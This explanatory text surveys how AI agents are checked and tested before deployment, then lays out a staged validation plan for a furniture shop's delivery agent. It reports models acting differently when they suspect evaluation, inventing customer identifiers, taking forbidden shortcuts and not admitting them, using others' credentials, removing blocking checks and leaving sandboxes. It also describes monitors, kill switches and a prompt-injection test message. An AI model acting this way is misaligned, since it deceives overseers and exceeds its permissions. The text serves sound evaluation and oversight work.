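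*AstroAgentBench* has only five test problems of each type, and the models it tested already have successors, so the ranking of the agents matters less than the ways they failed. Some of the stereo failures occurred because the instructions were ambiguous about which sideways direction was positive. The checker accepted only one reading, so an agent that chose the other got a low score because of a mistake in the specification.

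### What happens when a check blocks an agent

An agent that acts directly has no finished plan to submit, so its actions must be checked one at a time. According to Dantas and colleagues' summary of the most frequently cited result on such checks, blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 percent of tasks safely and correctly completed in most settings. The original study explains the low completion rate differently.

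*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of an airline or an online shop. The agent can look up and change records, and must follow written rules, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. Another language model plays the customer. A task counts as complete if the database ends in the right state, and as safe if the agent broke none of the rules.

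The researchers compared three designs. In the first, the agent's actions took effect immediately. In the second, the model planned, proposed an action and then checked its own proposal for general errors. The third added the written rules to the instructions for the check. The agent could revise a rejected proposal, but after three rejections the last version went through anyway. The researchers ran each design three times on each of 165 tasks with each of two models, for a total of 2,970 runs.

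This table compares having no check with having a check that included the rules:

| Model and setting | Complete, no check | Complete and safe, no check | Complete, with check | Complete and safe, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

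Safe completion was close to zero before any blocking, so the check didn't ruin tasks that the agents would otherwise have completed safely. The agents still completed about as many tasks as before, but the check failed to make their unsafe completions safe.

The 94 percent figure comes from one setting, GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, and is hard to reconcile with the study's audit. The audit found made-up or unsupported data, such as invented customer numbers, in 93.7 percent of that model's shop runs. To stop 94 percent of those violations, the check would have had to reject far more proposals than the study records. The check and the audit probably counted different things.

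In one run without a check, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but didn't want to share identifying information. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the system returned an account, and the agent completed the task. The audit was meant to find runs like this, which someone looking only at the final database would have marked as a success.

A check that reads only the text of a proposal may miss an invented identifier. In this case, the same model also wrote and judged the proposals, so both steps could share the same errors. Sah and colleagues suggest using a program to confirm that every identifier came from an earlier lookup, but they have not yet tested it.

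The check sometimes worked as intended. In an airline task, the agent tried to change a flight without confirming who the customer was. After the check rejected the attempt, the agent apologised, asked for either a passport number or an email address and postcode, and finished the task safely. But such recoveries were rare. Runs with no rejection and no technical error succeeded 21.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.7 percent for runs with a rejection and 7.7 percent for runs with both. Harder tasks may cause more rejections and errors, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the check.

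The designs with a check processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, which is the "tax" in the title. Both models are small and far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and nobody has repeated the study with stronger ones, so its percentages are a poor guide to current agents. Its way of measuring is more durable, because counting only blocked actions doesn't show whether the agent can still do its job, and counting only completed tasks misses the John Does.

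### Why a passed test may not predict use

Unlike a rover's scheduler, which cannot distinguish Mars from a laboratory, a language model can often infer that it is being tested from an invented company name or a tool that gives inconsistent answers. It may then behave differently than it would in deployment.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models before release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that one recent model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as intended. The model may not act differently when it considers this possibility, but if it does, the tests contain little evidence about its ordinary behaviour. Suppose the shop's agent passes 300 tests and suspects a test in 96 percent of them. Only 12 runs then show how it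 behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Twelve passes limit its failure rate in those conditions to about 22 percent, whereas 300 would limit it to 1 percent.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure that effect using Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, Anthropic found internal activity linking the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic didn't report whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much, which readers would need to know to correct the test results.

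Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respected warnings while they worked. The study compared a safety test with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test.

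In 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test runs, the models wrote in their reasoning that someone was evaluating them, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of runs in real use. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of runs where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 percent of runs where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because a model that expects a trick may treat a genuine warning as part of it. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Still, the study means that a team can't simply assume test results are too optimistic and subtract a margin.

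Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching what it does. In October 2026, AISI published experiments in which researchers paused models partway through a simulated cybersecurity task, then either let them continue or asked them about the next step. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models often took an action that they described as harmful when asked directly. The experiments covered only cybersecurity tasks, so the mismatch may be smaller elsewhere. Still, a shop that asks its agent "Would you ever pay an invoice twice?" can't rely on the answer to predict how the agent will handle invoices.

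A model's account of its past behaviour can be unreliable too. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, and all five sometimes tried shortcuts that the rules didn't allow. When asked, the models both identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Testers therefore need a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't edit, and an oracle that checks those actions as well as the result.

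### What laboratories do before release

Laboratories now try not to rely on a single kind of evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

OpenAI has the least evidence about how a model behaves during research, so at that stage it depends mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which restrict what the model can reach. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. As a model gains more access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. Perseverance's planner also gained its powers in steps, though a rover can't try to get around its restrictions.

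OpenAI has also adopted safety cases. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model works as an agent must have an approved safety case. A central service called Control Room authorises each request for output and can cut off a job within 35 seconds. If the service fails, all requests stop, much as a spacecraft enters safe mode. The speed of a stop matters because an agent that made one payment a second could make 35 more before the stop took effect.

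Infobae describes three ways OpenAI measures its models' behaviour. OpenAI compares successive models on fixed tests, observes models during training and use to see how they behave in ordinary work, and runs auditing agents with large computing budgets to search for failures. These audits have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. Like adaptive stress testing, the audits can find possible failures but do not measure how often they will occur.

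*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Most tasks were impossible to complete without leaving the sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But its output included suspicions that it was being tested more often than that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Better recognition of tests could explain part of the fall from 39 percent. AISI and two other organisations also tested the underlying model before release.

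The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that these reviews influence release decisions. But they examine a model for general use, and no laboratory has tested one with the furniture shop's carriers, customers and bank account, so the shop needs its own test plan.

### A validation plan for a delivery agent

Suppose the shop sends out 40 orders a day, and delivery costs $60 on average. The agent will read orders and messages, choose carriers, book delivery times and pay. The owner begins with rules that a program can check:

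| Need | Check |
|---|---|
| Nobody pays twice | Each order number has at most one payment |
| Furniture goes to the right place | The address in the booking matches the order |
| Losses stay small | No booking costs more than $120, and no day more than $3,000 |
| Customers are at home | The delivery falls on a date the customer accepted |
| No order disappears | By 17:00, each order has a booking or is with a member of staff |

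The last rule stops the agent from satisfying the others by doing nothing.

Most of the spending is on bookings that can wait a few minutes, so the agent writes these as a single plan each morning. A program applies the rules to the whole plan and compares its cost with that of a schedule produced by ordinary optimisation software. The agent acts directly only when something changes during the day, such as when a carrier cancels.

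Every payment passes through a gate, a small program that holds the card details and keeps them hidden from the agent. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes the trade-off in designing such a check, which must refuse enough to prevent harm but admit enough to be useful. The shop sets its gate to refuse doubtful payments, because staff can approve a good booking later but may not recover money from a bad one. Each refusal includes the reason. After two refusals, the order goes to a member of staff, and no payment goes through merely because the agent has kept trying.

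The gate looks up each order in records that the agent can't change, so an invented order number fails. It also prevents duplicate payments, a common problem with retries. If a carrier's system takes $60 but crashes before confirming the booking, the agent may try to pay again. The gate refuses because it has already recorded a payment for that order.

Staff test the gate without the agent by sending it a booking for $121, a repeated payment, a wrong address and an order that doesn't exist. The agent needs separate tests because, even if the gate works perfectly, the agent could stay within every limit and still pay $115 for each of 26 deliveries that should have cost $60.

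The testers choose six conditions with three values each: the size of the item, the customer's dates, the carriers available, the type of message, the state of the payment system and the money left for the day. One type of message contains an instruction that the agent should ignore, such as a request to send refunds to a stranger's account. There are 729 combinations, but 12 tests can cover every pair of values from different conditions. The testers run each test 20 times, for 240 runs in total. A mistake with a 10 percent chance of occurring in each run of a test then has an 88 percent chance of appearing at least once in that test's 20 runs.

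The testers also run some extra tests for the agent's habits. In one, the first carrier on the list charges $110 and the fifth charges $55, so the testers can see how far down the list the agent searches. In a metamorphic test, they add a cheaper carrier and check that the average bill doesn't rise. They judge each run from the payment records and an untouched copy of the order, since an agent can make a late delivery look on time by changing the promised date.

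The names, prices and messages in these tests come from old orders, because "Test Customer 1" would give the game away. Even so, the most convincing evidence will come from real work, which the shop introduces in stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, 8 days | Propose bookings while staff make their own | No serious mistake in 320 orders |
| Approval, 25 days | Book after a member of staff agrees | No serious mistake in 1,000 more proposals |
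| Small limits, 25 days | Book alone up to $60, and $600 a day | No serious mistake in those bookings |
| Full limits | Book alone up to $120, and $3,000 a day | Staff review 50 random bookings a week |

Before starting, the owner defines a serious mistake as a wrong address, a wrong date or a double payment. These mistakes count even when the gate blocks the proposal, because they show what would happen if the gate failed.

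If the agent makes no mistakes in the shadow stage, the shop can be 95 percent confident that the agent makes a serious mistake on fewer than 1 percent of similar orders. That could still mean nearly three serious mistakes a week, so a person approves each booking in the next stage. After 1,320 orders without a mistake, the upper limit falls to 0.23 percent, or about one every 11 days. These limits assume that future orders resemble past ones and that mistakes don't come in clusters. A trial in March is weak evidence about the week before Christmas, so the shop requires approval again that week.

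In the shadow stage, the agent works on real orders, but customers can't react to its messages because they never see them. The approval stage is the first to test the agent in real conversations. Staff may start to approve everything after a few quiet days, so the owner mixes 20 deliberately wrong proposals into the 1,000 and counts how many the staff catch. If they miss five, their approval is a weaker safeguard than it seemed, and the absence of recorded mistakes is weaker evidence that the agent makes few.

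The shop also compares the agent's behaviour in tests and in use. If the agent passed 10 percent of test orders to staff but passes only 3 percent of similar real orders to them, the tests may have made it unusually cautious. Someone then has to read a sample of the real orders it handled itself.

When the supplier releases a new model, the shop keeps the old one for as long as the contract allows. The new model repeats the 240 test runs, spends eight days in the shadow stage and starts again with small limits. If the old model becomes unavailable before the new one has passed, staff book the deliveries themselves. They still do this one day a month to stay in practice.
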